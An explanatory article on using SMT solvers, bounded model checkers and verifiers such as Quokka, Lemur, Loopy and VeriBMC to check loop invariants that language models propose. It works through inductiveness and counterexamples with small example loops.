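# Checking program invariants written by language models with SMT solvers, symbolic execution and theorem provers

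## What are invariants and predicates, and which tools can check them?

Program verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as intended on every input, whereas a test shows this only for the inputs tried. Much of a correctness proof is routine work that software can do. The hard part is finding the intermediate statements the proof depends on, especially the one needed for each loop, called a loop invariant. For decades, programmers wrote invariants by hand or used specialised search programs to find them. Since about 2023, researchers have also asked large language models, which are trained to predict text and code, to propose them. These proposals may be wrong, so a separate tool that follows fixed logical rules has to check them.

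### States, predicates and specifications

A program's state consists of the values of its variables at one moment. A predicate is a statement about those values that is true or false in each state. For example, x > 0 is true in states where x is positive and false in all others. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012) note in *Loop invariants* that a predicate can also be treated as the set of states in which it is true. A stronger predicate is then a smaller set.

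Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models*, illustrate the remaining terms with a loop that moves the value of x into y, one unit at a time:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - 1
    y = y + 1
```

Suppose that x starts at a non-negative number n and y starts at 0. These assumptions form the precondition, the predicate assumed to hold before the program runs. The postcondition, the predicate that must hold when the program finishes, is y = n. Together, the precondition and postcondition make up the specification. The whole claim is usually written as a Hoare triple, `{P} S {Q}`, which means that if P holds before the program S runs, Q holds when it finishes. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the triple with the braces around the program instead of the predicates.

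A triple describes a program's result only if the program finishes, so a program that runs forever satisfies every triple. This weaker guarantee is called partial correctness. Hoare's rules cannot be used to prove that a program terminates. That needs a separate argument, usually based on a quantity that falls with each iteration and cannot fall below zero, such as x in the example.

### Why a loop needs an invariant

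A tool can check code without loops by substitution. For x to equal 6 after the line `x = x + 1`, it must equal 5 before that line, and a tool can work backwards like this through any number of assignments and branches. *Practice*, a set of University of Washington course notes on building a small verifier, explains that no such rule exists for a `while` loop, because the loop may run any number of times. The loop in the example runs three times when n = 3 and a million times when n = 1,000,000, and the specification covers every n.

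A loop invariant is a predicate that holds every time execution reaches the head of the loop, so we can reason about one statement instead of all those iterations. Here, x + y = n and x ≥ 0 together are enough. The equation holds at the start because n + 0 = n. Each iteration subtracts one from x and adds one to y, so the sum doesn't change. The loop stops only when x is no longer positive. Since x ≥ 0, x must then be 0, which gives y = n for every n.

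A predicate is inductive if it holds on entry and each iteration preserves it, assuming only the predicate itself and the loop condition. A predicate can be true at the loop head on every run without being inductive. For example, y ≤ n is also true there on every run, but a state with y = n and x = 5 satisfies it, and one more iteration breaks it. No real run reaches that state, but y ≤ n does not exclude it, so assuming y ≤ n is not enough to prove that the next iteration preserves it. An inductive predicate may still be too weak to be useful. For instance, x ≥ 0 is inductive but implies nothing about y. An adequate invariant is inductive and strong enough to imply the postcondition when the loop ends.

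Furia and his co-authors studied 21 algorithms and found that invariants tend to be generalised postconditions. In the example, x + y = n is a looser form of the postcondition y = n and becomes y = n once x reaches 0. Patterns like this help in guessing invariants.

### Finding an invariant and checking one

Finding an adequate invariant is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can return the right answer for every program. Shoham (2018), in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants*, proved this even for formulas that can only add and compare integer variables and multiply them by constants.

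Shoham's proof uses a short program that takes a positive x and computes x² in y1 by repeated addition. A second loop computes 2x² in y2 the same way, and the program then asserts that y2 = 2·y1. Every statement is linear and the assertion always holds, but no linear invariant can prove it. Between the two loops, the reachable states lie on the parabola y1 = x². A linear formula describes finitely many convex regions, so one region must contain infinitely many points of the parabola with even x. If a region contains two such points, it also contains their midpoint. For example, the midpoint of x = 2, y1 = 4 and x = 4, y1 = 16 is x = 3, y1 = 10, whereas a real run would have y1 = 9. From that midpoint, the second loop computes y2 = 18, but 2·y1 is 20, so the assertion fails. Any linear formula that covers all the reachable states therefore also includes a state that leads to an error.

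Shoham proved that the existence of a linear invariant is undecidable by running one awkward program side by side with a two-counter machine, a minimal model of a computer. The combined program has a linear invariant exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that could tell whether the invariant exists would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Checking a candidate invariant is much easier than finding one. It means proving that the invariant holds on entry, that each iteration preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition on exit. For the three-line loop, these conditions are formulas in a logic that solvers can always decide. An invariant for the first loop of Shoham's program, however, needs a product of variables, y1 = x·(x − z1), where z1 counts the remaining iterations. According to Microsoft's guide to its Z3 solver, no correct procedure always terminates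 on integer formulas with such products. Language models can contribute to verification because finding an invariant is undecidable in general, but checking one is often decidable.

### The tools

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula over integers, bit vectors, arrays and similar data and searches for values that make it true. It returns "sat" with such values if it finds them, and "unsat" if it proves that none exist. To prove that a formula is valid, meaning true for all values, a verifier submits its negation to the solver. The formula is valid if the solver returns "unsat"; if it returns "sat", the values are a counterexample. The formulas usually come from a deductive verifier such as Dafny or Frama-C, which translates a program, its specification and its invariants into verification conditions. Each condition, if valid, shows that one step of the proof is correct.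 Common solvers include Z3, cvc5 and Bitwuzla, and *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) defines a shared input language for such tools.

A solver can return a third answer, "unknown". Some of its procedures may never terminate, so it works under a timeout, as the online textbook Forge explains, and returns "unknown" when time runs out. Frequent causes are quantifiers (expressions such as "for every index i") and products of variables. An "unknown" is not evidence that the formula is satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and small changes in how the formula is written can produce it. Another week of the University of Washington course gives an example in which Z3 shows a formula to be unsatisfiable in microseconds but returns "unknown" after a single annotation is added.

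A bounded model checker takes a number k and a program containing assertions, statements that must be true when execution reaches them. It unrolls the program to depth k, adds the negation of the assertion and passes the resulting formula to a solver. In *ESBMC*, a survey of one such tool, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) date the technique to 1999 and say its main strength is finding shallow bugs fast. The result is either a run that violates the assertion or a finding that no run within the bound does. Longer runs may still violate the assertion, and if the solver stops without an answer, so may runs within the bound. ESBMC and some of its competitors add k-induction, a proof rule that can extend the result to any number of iterations.

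A symbolic executor runs the program on symbols instead of numbers. At each branch it follows both sides and records the condition for each. At an assertion it uses a solver to check whether any input meets the conditions collected so far and breaks the assertion. The notes on symbolic execution in the University of Washington's *Practice* apply this to a function that computes the absolute value of a 32-bit integer and asserts that the result is not negative. The function has two paths, one for negative x and one for the rest. On the first, the solver returns x = −2,147,483,648. Its positive counterpart does not fit into 32 bits, so negating it gives the same negative number. A random test would have about a one in four billion chance of hitting that input. The number of paths can grow exponentially, so executors often stop before they have covered them all. Wellesley College's *Symbolic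 execution* points out that a run that leaves paths unexplored and finds no error is not a proof.

A first-order theorem prover, such as Vampire or E, takes a list of axioms and a conjecture, all written in the logic of "for all" and "there exists". It typically adds the negated conjecture to the axioms and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction, and this derivation is the proof. If the conjecture does not follow from the axioms, the search may go on forever, so after a timeout the conjecture may be false or may just need more time to prove. These provers generally handle heavily quantified statements better than SMT solvers do, but they are worse at arithmetic.

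An interactive prover, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, takes a statement and either a proof or instructions for building one. Its kernel, a small core program, checks each step and either accepts the proof or reports where it fails. Most of the reasoning comes from outside the prover, traditionally from a human expert, so the method takes a lot of work. The resulting proof holds for any number of loop iterations. A failed proof does not refute the statement, because a different proof may still succeed.

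### Sound, complete, undecided

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, given its model of the program, and complete if it accepts every true one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. No tool that always stops with a yes or a no can have both properties for all programs, and tools built for proof generally give up completeness. Not all authors use the terms this way. The Washington notes describe bounded model checking as sound and complete within its bound, meaning that every error it reports is real and it misses no error within the bound.

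A claim is therefore proved when a sound tool accepts it, refuted when somebody has a real execution that violates it, and undecided otherwise. It is easy to mistake an undecided claim for a refuted one. In one of the University of Washington exercises, a correct program adds up the numbers from 0 to n − 1, but its invariant gives only the range of the counter i and leaves out the running sum s. Z3 rejects the proof and returns i = 6, n = 6, s = 16, although the real program computes 15 for n = 6 and no run ever produces 16. This counterexample refutes the formula Z3 checked, and therefore the claim that the invariant suffices, but it leaves the program's correctness undecided. A stronger invariant proves the program correct.

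### Guess and check

Checking an invariant is much easier than finding one, so a guess-and-check design gives the two jobs to different programs, and only the checker has to be reliable. Just as a person can check that 7 divides 91 without knowing who claimed it, a program can check an invariant without knowing its source. If the checker is sound and accepts the candidate, the Hoare triple is valid, whether the candidate came from an expert, a language model or a random generator. A bad guess wastes computing time. The guarantee holds only if the guess is given to the checker as a claim to be checked, never as an assumption, because a false assumption can make anything provable.

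If a sound tool checks every proposed invariant, an unreliable proposer does not make verification unsound, but it does make it incomplete. In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline in which a language model proposes invariants and ESBMC checks them. The pipeline reports "unknown" when it runs out of attempts, though a good invariant may exist that the model never proposed. They also warn that a plausible but false invariant can mislead a developer who reads it without verifying it.

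The design is older than language models. In *A Data Driven Approach for Algebraic Loop Invariants*, Gupta, Hariharan and colleagues ran programs on concrete inputs, recorded the variables' values and derived polynomial equations that fitted the data. Because an equation that fits a few runs may fail on the next, they checked each candidate with an SMT solver, alternating between deriving equations and checking them.

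Other methods compute invariants from the program text. Abstract interpretation executes a program on descriptions of sets of states, such as systems of linear inequalities. It applies widening, a deliberate jump to a coarser description, to keep the description of a loop from growing forever. Coarser descriptions lead to false alarms, which are warnings about errors that cannot occur. There is no known way to avoid such heuristics. According to *Completeness in static analysis by abstract interpretation, a personal point of view* (2022), no algorithm is known that decides, for any nontrivial class of programs, whether an invariant made of any number of linear inequalities exists. Constraint solving starts from a template such as a·x + b·y ≤ c and searches for coefficients that make it inductive. This works only if the right invariant has the shape of the template.

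Researchers used machine learning to find invariants before they used language models. Kamath and colleagues list decision trees, reinforcement learning over graph neural networks, and networks designed to learn logical formulas. *LLM Meets Bounded Model Checking* (2024) reports that such methods depended heavily on labelled training data and performed unevenly. Examples of programs paired with their invariants are scarce and hard to produce. Large language models are already trained on a great deal of code, including some with formal annotations, and Pirzada and colleagues observe that they can often write a plausible candidate invariant from the program text alone, without task-specific training.

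## How does a solver decide whether a proposed invariant is good enough?

A plausible candidate may be false, or true but of no use in the proof. A checker tests for both by breaking the question into three formulas. Let P be the precondition, B the loop condition, Q the postcondition and I the candidate. The candidate proves the Hoare triple for the loop if all three formulas are valid:

```
initiation:     P ⇒ I
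preservation:   I ∧ B ∧ step ⇒ I'
sufficiency:    I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q
```

The symbol ⇒ means "implies", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The formula "step" describes one pass through the loop body, with a prime marking a variable's value after the pass. For the line `x = x + 1`, "step" is x' = x + 1. I' is the candidate invariant with every variable primed, so it describes the state after the pass.

These formulas are enough, by induction. Initiation ensures that the candidate holds when execution first reaches the head of the loop. Preservation ensures that if it holds on one arrival and the loop continues, it holds on the next. The candidate therefore holds on every arrival, including the last, when B is false, and sufficiency then gives Q. A predicate is inductive if it meets initiation and preservation, and adequate if it also meets sufficiency. Pirzada and colleagues, however, call a predicate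 inductive only if it meets all three conditions.

### Turning the conditions into queries

To prove each condition, a checker sends its negation to an SMT solver. An implication fails only in a state where its left side is true and its right side is false, which gives three queries:

```
initiation fails if possible:     P ∧ ¬I
preservation fails if possible:   I ∧ B ∧ step ∧ ¬I'
sufficiency fails if possible:    I ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬Q
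```

An "unsat" proves the condition, and the values that come with a "sat" are a counterexample to it.

Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, built a pipeline of this kind around Z3. The language model writes its candidate in the solver's input language, and a script inserts it into a template that already contains the negated conditions for the program. The solver must check the three negations separately. In the paper's description of the verifier, Z3 checks each one, but the short listing puts all three before a single solve command. Run as written, the listing would search for one set of values that violates all three conditions at once. A candidate that met initiation but failed the other two conditions would then produce "unsat" and look like a success.

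A checker can also express the conditions as small programs. *LIV* (Beyer and Spiessl, 2023) splits a C program at its loops into loop-free pieces and gives each piece to an existing verifier. The piece for preservation gives the variables arbitrary values, assumes the candidate invariant and the loop condition, runs the loop body once and asserts the invariant again. Because each condition has its own program, a failure shows which condition broke. Beyer and Spiessl tested LIV on 21 programs whose annotated invariants were supposed to be sufficient. It rejected three, and inspection confirmed that their invariants were inadequate.

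### Four candidates for one loop

In *Quokka* (2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues use the target x ≠ 700 to illustrate the difference between a correct invariant and a useful one. The following loop has that target:

```
x = 3
while (any number of times):
    x = x + 7
assert x != 700
```

At the loop head, x takes the values 3, 10, 17 and so on, going from 696 to 703. It never equals 700, so the assertion always holds if integers have no upper limit. An unsigned 32-bit variable would wrap around after passing its maximum and eventually equal 700.

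The loop may stop or continue in any state, so its condition adds no information and drops out of the formulas. A candidate has to be true of 3. If it is true of x, it has to be true of x + 7, and it has to exclude 700. Here is how four candidates fare:

| Candidate | Initiation | Preservation | Sufficiency | True on every run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | passes | passes | fails at x = 700 | yes |
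| x < 700 | passes | fails, for example at x = 696 | passes | no |
| x ≠ 700 | passes | fails at x = 693 | passes | yes |
| x mod 7 = 3 | passes | passes | passes | yes |

Adding 7 to a positive number gives a positive number, so x > 0 is inductive. But it also allows x = 700, so it doesn't help prove the assertion, even though it is true of the program.

The candidate x < 700 rules out x = 700, but it is false. After 99 iterations x is 3 + 99 × 7 = 696, and one more iteration makes it 703.

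The candidate x ≠ 700 is true on every run and is sufficient because it is the assertion itself, but it fails the preservation check. The value 693 satisfies the candidate, but adding 7 gives 700, which violates it. No run reaches 693, because it is a multiple of 7 and every value x takes leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. The solver can't use this fact to rule out 693, because neither the candidate nor the rest of the preservation formula contains it.

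The last candidate, x mod 7 = 3, states the missing fact. This is its preservation query in the language that Z3 reads, where operators come before their arguments:

```
(declare-const x Int)
(declare-const x_next Int)
(assert (= (mod x 7) 3))
(assert (= x_next (+ x 7)))
(assert (not (= (mod x_next 7) 3)))
(check-sat)
```

The first two assertions after the declarations encode the candidate and the loop body. The third states that the candidate is false after the body runs. If x leaves remainder 3, then x = 7q + 3 for some integer q, so x + 7 = 7(q + 1) + 3, which also leaves remainder 3. No values satisfy all three assertions, so the solver returns "unsat". Initiation holds because 3 mod 7 is 3, and sufficiency holds because 700 = 7 × 100 leaves remainder 0. For the candidate x ≠ 700, the corresponding query returns "sat", and the command `get-model`, which *Getting Started with Z3* explains,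 then prints x = 693.

### What a failed check means

Bradley's *Understanding IC3*, a paper about a model-checking algorithm, calls a state like 693 a counterexample to induction. Such a state satisfies the candidate but leads in one step to a state that does not, and it may or may not occur in a real run. For x < 700, the solver can return any integer from 693 to 699, of which only 696 is reachable. For x ≠ 700, it can return only 693, which is unreachable. The preservation query contains the candidate and the loop body but not the starting value, so the solver cannot tell whether the state it returns is reachable. It may return 693 for both candidates, although only x ≠ 700 is a true invariant.

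A failed preservation or sufficiency check does not by itself show whether a candidate invariant is true, because the counterexample may be a state that no run reaches. Bharti and colleagues describe a benchmark program in which the candidate sn = i − 1 passed the initiation and preservation checks, and so was true, but failed the sufficiency check. Z3 returned a counterexample with i = 0, and the repaired invariant added i ≥ 1, which excludes that state.

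A failed initiation check, by contrast, shows that the candidate is false, because a real run begins in the state that violates it. This holds provided that P describes exactly the real starting states. When one loop follows another, a checker may have only the earlier loop's invariant to describe the starting states of the later one, and that invariant can allow states that never occur. A failure in such a state doesn't show that the candidate is false.

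Tools do not always distinguish false candidates from true ones that are not inductive. The pipeline of Pirzada and colleagues splits candidates into small parts, tests each part for initiation and preservation, and labels those that fail "disprovable". One of their examples is y = 0 in a program where y starts with an arbitrary value, which is false. The pipeline would also apply this label to x ≠ 700 in the add-7 loop, although that claim is true.

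Part of an invariant can also fail on its own but be needed in combination with other parts, so a checker that discards every part that fails alone can lose the whole proof. Bradley gives the example of a loop in which x and y both start at 1, and each pass simultaneously replaces both with x + y. The target, y ≥ 1, is not inductive, because a state with x = −1 and y = 1 leads to y = 0. The condition x ≥ 0 is not inductive on its own either, because a state with x = 0 and y = −1 leads to x = −1. Together the two conditions are inductive, because if x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, then x + y ≥ 1, so both still hold after the next pass.

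A failed preservation check also doesn't show whether the candidate needs to be stronger or weaker. The candidate appears on both sides of the preservation formula, so strengthening it gives the checker more to assume and more to prove. Consider four candidates for the loop that adds 7 to x, ordered from weakest to strongest. The predicate "true", which every state satisfies, passes preservation, x ≠ 700 fails, x mod 7 = 3 passes, and x = 3 fails because the next value is 10.

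One response to 693 is to exclude it and check again. The solver then returns 686, because 686 + 7 = 693, and after that 679. Over unbounded integers this never ends, since the multiples of 7 continue below zero. Adding the candidate x > 0, which was too weak alone, stops it and gives an adequate but clumsy invariant, "x is positive and is not one of the 100 multiples of 7 from 7 to 700". Bradley notes that in a system with finitely many states, excluding counterexamples in this way always ends in either a proof or a real error. For programs like this one, a person or a tool has to generalise from the counterexamples, and a language model can try to do so when asked to repair a failed candidate.

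### Quokka's two queries

The preservation query cannot distinguish 693 from 696 because it starts from an arbitrary state. A full verifier starts from the beginning of the program and tries to prove or refute an assertion in it without any help. Wei and colleagues built Quokka on this kind of tool, mainly UAutomizer, a verifier for C that searches for its own invariants. They require the verifier's "proved" and "refuted" answers to be correct, while "unknown" can mean that it ran out of time or approaches to try.

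Quokka checks a candidate invariant with two queries. The candidate query inserts it as an assertion at its chosen place, typically the loop head, and the verifier tries to prove that it holds there on every run of the original program. The target query inserts it at the same place as an assumption, and the verifier tries to prove the original assertion. An assumption has no effect if its condition is true, but if the condition is false, it ends the run immediately without reporting an error.

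Quokka starts both queries at once, so the total time is closer to that of the slower query than to the sum. Three rules turn the answers into a verdict on the target:

1. If the target query returns "refuted", the target is refuted, whatever the candidate query returns.
2. If the candidate query returns "proved" and the target query does not return "refuted", the verdict is the target query's answer, either "proved" or "unknown".
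3. If the candidate query does not return "proved" and the target query does not return "refuted", the verdict is "unknown".

For the add-7 loop with the candidate x mod 7 = 3, both queries return "proved" if the verifier finishes, so the target is proved. With the candidate x < 700, the target query also succeeds, because the assumption ends every run that reaches 703 and the remaining states are all below 700. But the candidate is false, so the candidate query cannot return "proved", and the verdict is "unknown". Without the candidate query, a proof that rests on a false assumption could be accepted. For example, assuming x < 0 would end every run before it began, so the target query would succeed for any target.

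### Why the verdicts are correct

Wei and colleagues prove that a verdict of "proved" or "refuted" is always right if the verifier is sound in both answers. Their proof works because an assumption can cut a program's run short but cannot add a run or change the values in one.

A verdict of "proved" means that the target holds in the original program. Only rule 2 can produce this verdict, so both queries must have returned "proved". Since the verifier is sound, the candidate holds whenever a run of the original program reaches the place where Quokka inserted it. The assumption therefore never ends a run, and the program with the assumption has the same runs as the original. In the target query, the verifier proved the target for all these runs.

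Only rule 1 can produce a verdict of "refuted". In that case, the verifier has established that some run of the program with the assumption violates the target assertion. The assumption must have held each time the run reached it, because otherwise the run would have ended there. The same steps with the same values are therefore also a run of the original program, which lacks the assumption, and that run violates the target too.

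A run that breaks an assertion refutes it, even if the run was found under a false assumption. Suppose the assertion in the add-7 loop were x ≠ 696 and the language model proposed x < 700. The proposal is false, but every state in the run 3, 10, 17, …, 696 satisfies it, and the last state breaks the assertion. Anyone can replay that run on the original program. By contrast, when an SMT solver reports x = 700 as a violation of sufficiency for x > 0, it has found only a state that fits the formula, with no run leading to it.

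The proof also requires that evaluating the assumption doesn't change any variables. In C, an expression can change a variable while computing a truth value, as `a += 1` does. Inserting such an expression would produce a different program, and neither half of the argument would hold. Before calling the verifier, Quokka therefore rejects any candidate that modifies variables.

The underlying method comes from *Lemur* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023), which defines assumptions this way and states both facts used above: if a candidate holds and the target follows from it, the target holds too, and a target that fails under an assumption also fails without it. Lemur applies these facts recursively. Once the target follows from a candidate, the candidate becomes the new target, and the language model may propose further candidates to prove it.

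Lemur can also use a candidate that is false on some runs, by proving the target twice, once assuming the candidate and once assuming its negation. This works only if the candidate keeps one truth value throughout each run, which Wu and colleagues call being stable. Suppose the target for the add-7 loop is x ≠ 710, which is false because x reaches 710 after 101 iterations. Assuming x < 700 ends every run by 703, before x can reach 710. Assuming x ≥ 700 ends every run immediately, since x starts at 3. The false target therefore follows in both cases, because x < 700 is not stable and changes from true to false during the run that reaches 710.

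### Candidates that are true but not inductive

Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues point out in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* that a checker can confirm an inductive invariant without examining the whole program. Quokka's candidate query is less simple but accepts more candidates. It tests whether the candidate holds on every run, and the verifier may use any proof it can find. Given x ≠ 700, UAutomizer could in principle discover x mod 7 = 3, which implies the candidate, prove it, and return "proved". A checker restricted to the three conditions would reject the same candidate. Wei and colleagues chose UAutomizer over Frama-C partly because Frama-C has no built-in ability to find invariants.

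In practice the verifier may not find the missing fact. Wu and colleagues give the example of a loop in which an unsigned 32-bit x starts at 0, increases by 4 each time, and must never equal 30. The example closely follows a task from SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers. Of the 24 participating tools, 19 failed on that task, including UAutomizer, that year's overall winner. The invariant x mod 4 = 0 makes the task easy, and it still holds after wraparound because 2³² is a multiple of 4. Proposing x ≠ 30 would not help, because the candidate query would then be the original problem. Wei and colleagues found that such restatements of the assertion were common among the candidates on which Quokka timed out.

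A success is also harder to interpret because the verifier can find its own proof. If the candidate is true but irrelevant, such as x > 0 in the add-7 loop, the verifier may still prove the target by finding x mod 7 = 3 unaided. The verdict is then correct, but the language model contributed nothing to it. Beyer and Spiessl saw a similar problem in two validators based on the verifier CPAchecker, which often ignored the invariants they were given and confirmed results that those invariants could not support. They designed LIV to rule this out by giving the verifier loop-free programs, so that it has no loop to find a different invariant for. Quokka, by contrast, is meant to speed up verification, so Wei and colleagues compare its running time with that of the verifier alone.

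A full verifier can also fail where the three conditions would be trivial to check. In one of the timeouts that Wei and colleagues examined, two variables c and y start at 0 and each increases by 1 per iteration, and the model proposed c = y. Initiation is 0 = 0, and preservation requires that c = y implies c + 1 = y + 1, which an SMT solver can prove immediately. But the program also updates x with the fifth power of y and asserts a sixth-degree polynomial equation inside the loop. UAutomizer, which analyzed the whole program, did not prove c = y within its time limit.

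## What happens to proposals that fail the check?

A rejected invariant often contains parts of the right one. Instead of discarding the whole proposal and asking the language model for another, several tools save its clauses and build new candidates from them. Clauses are the smaller statements that are joined by "and" or "or" to form the invariant. Other tools tell the model about the failure or use failures as training data.

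### Deleting clauses until the rest is inductive

Kamath and colleagues built Loopy, which asks GPT-4 for up to 15 answers to the same prompt and checks each one with Frama-C. If no answer passes, Loopy pools the clauses from all of them and applies Houdini, a deletion algorithm that is older than language models:

```
pool = all clauses from all answers
while pool is not empty:
    check the program, using every clause in pool
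    if everything passes:             return pool
    if some clauses do not parse:     delete them
    else if some clauses fail initiation or preservation:
                                      delete them
    else:                             give up (pool is too weak)
give up (nothing is left)
```

Each round of Houdini tests every clause while assuming all the others. For the add-7 loop with the target x ≠ 700, suppose the candidate clauses are x > 0, x < 700, x ≠ 700 and x mod 7 = 3. In the first round only x < 700 fails, because x = 696 satisfies all four clauses and leads to 703. The clause x ≠ 700 would fail on its own, because x = 693 leads to 700, but it passes here because x mod 7 = 3 excludes 693. After Houdini deletes x < 700, the other three clauses pass together and prove the target.

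Houdini needs few checks because it never puts back a clause it has deleted. Every failed check either ends the search or deletes at least one clause, so a pool of 30 clauses needs at most 30 checks, even though it has more than a billion subsets. In general, the number of checks grows no faster than the number of clauses.

Houdini also keeps any set of clauses in the pool that are inductive together. While they all remain, every check assumes all of them, perhaps along with others, and an extra assumption cannot make a valid implication invalid. Each of these clauses therefore passes every round, so Houdini ends with the largest inductive subset of the pool. This argument requires a solver that proves every valid condition. Loopy gives its solvers three seconds each and counts a timeout as a failure, so it could delete a good clause. However, raising the limit to ten seconds did not increase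 the number of programs that Frama-C verified.

Pooling can succeed even when every individual answer fails. In one of Loopy's test programs, each pass adds 1 to x if an arbitrary input is non-zero, leaves the loop if x has reached n, and then reads a new input. The proof needs x < n at the loop head. One of GPT-4's answers contained "if the input is 0, then x < n" and another contained "if the input is not 0, then x < n". The second clause is not inductive alone, because it allows x = n while the input is 0, and the next input may be non-zero. When the clauses are pooled, Houdini keeps both, and together they imply x < n.

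Houdini cannot add a clause that the model never proposed, and it cannot join clauses with "or". Kamath and colleagues examined 61 programs for which Loopy never found an adequate invariant. In 44 of them, the invariant needed an "or" because the loop had several phases or might not run at all.

### Recombining the clauses

When a candidate fails, LaM4Inv, the tool in *LLM Meets Bounded Model Checking*, splits it at each "and" and deletes a clause only if the bounded model checker ESBMC finds a real run that violates it within 10 iterations. One example program starts with a positive mid, lo = 0 and hi = 2·mid. Each pass of the loop adds 1 to lo and subtracts 1 from both hi and mid. The loop stops when mid reaches 0, and lo should then equal hi. None of GPT's four answers was adequate, but the clause hi − lo = 2·mid appeared in one and mid ≥ 0 in two others.

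On its own, the equation allows lo = 0, mid = −1 and hi = −2, a state in which the loop has stopped and lo differs from hi. A filter that deleted every clause with a counterexample would delete the equation. No run of the program reaches the counterexample state, so ESBMC finds no violation and LaM4Inv keeps the equation. LaM4Inv then joins the surviving clauses with "and", and an SMT solver accepts the result.

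This filter keeps true clauses that are not inductive, but it can also keep false ones. In the add-7 loop, x < 700 first fails after 100 iterations, so a search of 10 iterations would miss the violation. LaM4Inv never removes a clause from its set of survivors, so every later conjunction of the survivors would include the false clause and fail. LaM4Inv could then succeed only if the model wrote a complete invariant itself. The LaM4Inv paper describes this problem in a loop that runs a million times, where the model proposed an invariant that first fails after 500,000 iterations.

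In *Clause2Inv*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask the model only for single comparisons, without "and" or "or", and use a program to combine them. They do this because they found that tools often guess the right comparisons long before combining them correctly. Code2Inv, an older tool based on reinforcement learning, had produced both halves of one invariant by its 13th guess but did not combine them correctly until its 225th.

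The loop in that example starts with x = 0 and adds 1 while x < n. If n is not negative, x must equal n when the loop ends. The clause x ≤ n is almost enough, but it is false on entry when n is negative. The invariant "x ≤ n or x = 0" also holds in that case.

Clause2Inv uses the failed condition to decide how to combine clauses. A candidate that fails initiation excludes a real starting state, so the tool weakens it by adding an alternative with "or". A candidate that fails sufficiency allows too many states, so the tool strengthens it with "and". A preservation failure could call for either change, so the tool tries both. It also stores every counterexample, drops the combinations that a stored counterexample rules out, and sends the shortest remaining one to the solver. In the example, the solver rejected x ≤ n on entry, the next prompts directed the model to the precondition, and x =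 0 appeared in the third round. The full run took 10.8 seconds.

### A worked example from VeriBMC

VeriBMC, the pipeline of Pirzada and colleagues, combines several of these steps. They demonstrate it on this program, in which y can start with any value:

```
x = 1
while x <= 10:
    y = 10 - x
    x = x + 1
assert y < 10
```

VeriBMC first runs ESBMC without an invariant. If ESBMC cannot decide the program, VeriBMC generates simple comparisons between the variables and constants, at most 60 in this case, and tests each for initiation and preservation. ESBMC proves x ≥ 0 and x ≥ 1, but these do not restrict y and so cannot prove the assertion. Only then does VeriBMC call the language model, giving it the clauses that ESBMC has already proved. The model proposes:

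```
y = 0  and  (x = 1  or  x + y = 11)
```

VeriBMC handles the proposal in three steps:

1. It gives ESBMC the whole proposal, which fails because y = 0 need not hold on entry. The last pass does set y to 10 − 10 = 0, so the clause describes the end of the loop correctly.
2. It splits the proposal at "and" and tests the two parts separately. ESBMC refutes y = 0, and VeriBMC discards it. The other part passes. It holds on entry because x = 1, and every pass changes y to 10 − x and x to x + 1, which always add up to 11.
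3. It joins all the proved clauses and checks the whole program again. When the loop stops, x > 10. Since x cannot then be 1, x + y = 11 must hold, which gives y = 11 − x ≤ 0. This is less than 10, so ESBMC accepts the proof.

The earlier clauses x ≥ 0 and x ≥ 1 are not needed for this argument, because x > 10 already rules out x = 1. The model's "or" is essential, because x + y = 11 alone would have failed on entry, and deleting clauses would not have repaired it.

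Loopy solved the same program by asking the model for a repair. GPT-4 had proposed y < 10 and y = 10 − (x − 1), which is the same equation in another form. Both fail on entry to the loop. Given Frama-C's error message, GPT-4 added "x = 1 or" to each, and Frama-C verified the program.

VeriBMC tests clauses one at a time, so it would discard "if the input is not 0, then x < n" from Loopy's example unless the model proposed it together with its companion clause and no false clauses. Houdini keeps this clause.

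### Making the unproved candidate the next goal

When a candidate would prove the target but has not been proved yet, Wu and colleagues' method, Lemur, makes the candidate the new target. Suppose the model proposes x ≠ 693 for the add-7 loop. The target x ≠ 700 follows, because x starts at 3 and can reach 700 only from 693. If the verifier cannot prove x ≠ 693 unaided, Lemur prompts the model for a predicate that would help. If the model proposes x mod 7 = 3, the verifier can prove it and then use it to prove x ≠ 693, from which x ≠ 700 follows.

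A chain of proposals can also fail. If the model proposes x < 700, the target again follows, but the verifier may refute the proposal by finding the run that reaches 703. Lemur then backtracks to the earlier goal and tries a different proposal. The model could also keep proposing x ≠ 686, x ≠ 679 and so on, each as hard to prove as the last, so a practical version has to limit the search. Wu and colleagues give an algorithm that always terminates.

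This search can be slow because Lemur often has to wait for one answer before choosing the next question. In the LaM4Inv experiments, Lemur needed the language model for 51 of the problems it solved, averaging 5.2 proposals and 33.6 seconds on each.

### Telling the model what went wrong

A tool can also include information about the failure in the next prompt. Bharti and colleagues send the model Z3's counterexample, or the error message if the candidate did not parse, and ask for an invariant that fixes the problem. On 133 benchmark programs, their pipeline needed one to five rounds.

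LaM4Inv's prompt gives the model the counterexample, the name of the failed condition and a suggestion, for instance that the candidate was too strict. With this feedback, GPT-4-Turbo solved 309 of 316 problems, up from 246 without it. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, improved only from 231 to 233. Because the prompt included all three kinds of feedback, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the counterexample from that of the other two.

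More feedback usually means more attempts, so a fair test of feedback has to hold the number of attempts constant. Kamath and colleagues did this with Loopy. It solved 383 of 469 programs using fifteen independent answers followed by Houdini, and 398 using eight independent answers and up to seven repair attempts, also with Houdini. The repair prompt contained Frama-C's error message and advice for each kind of failure.

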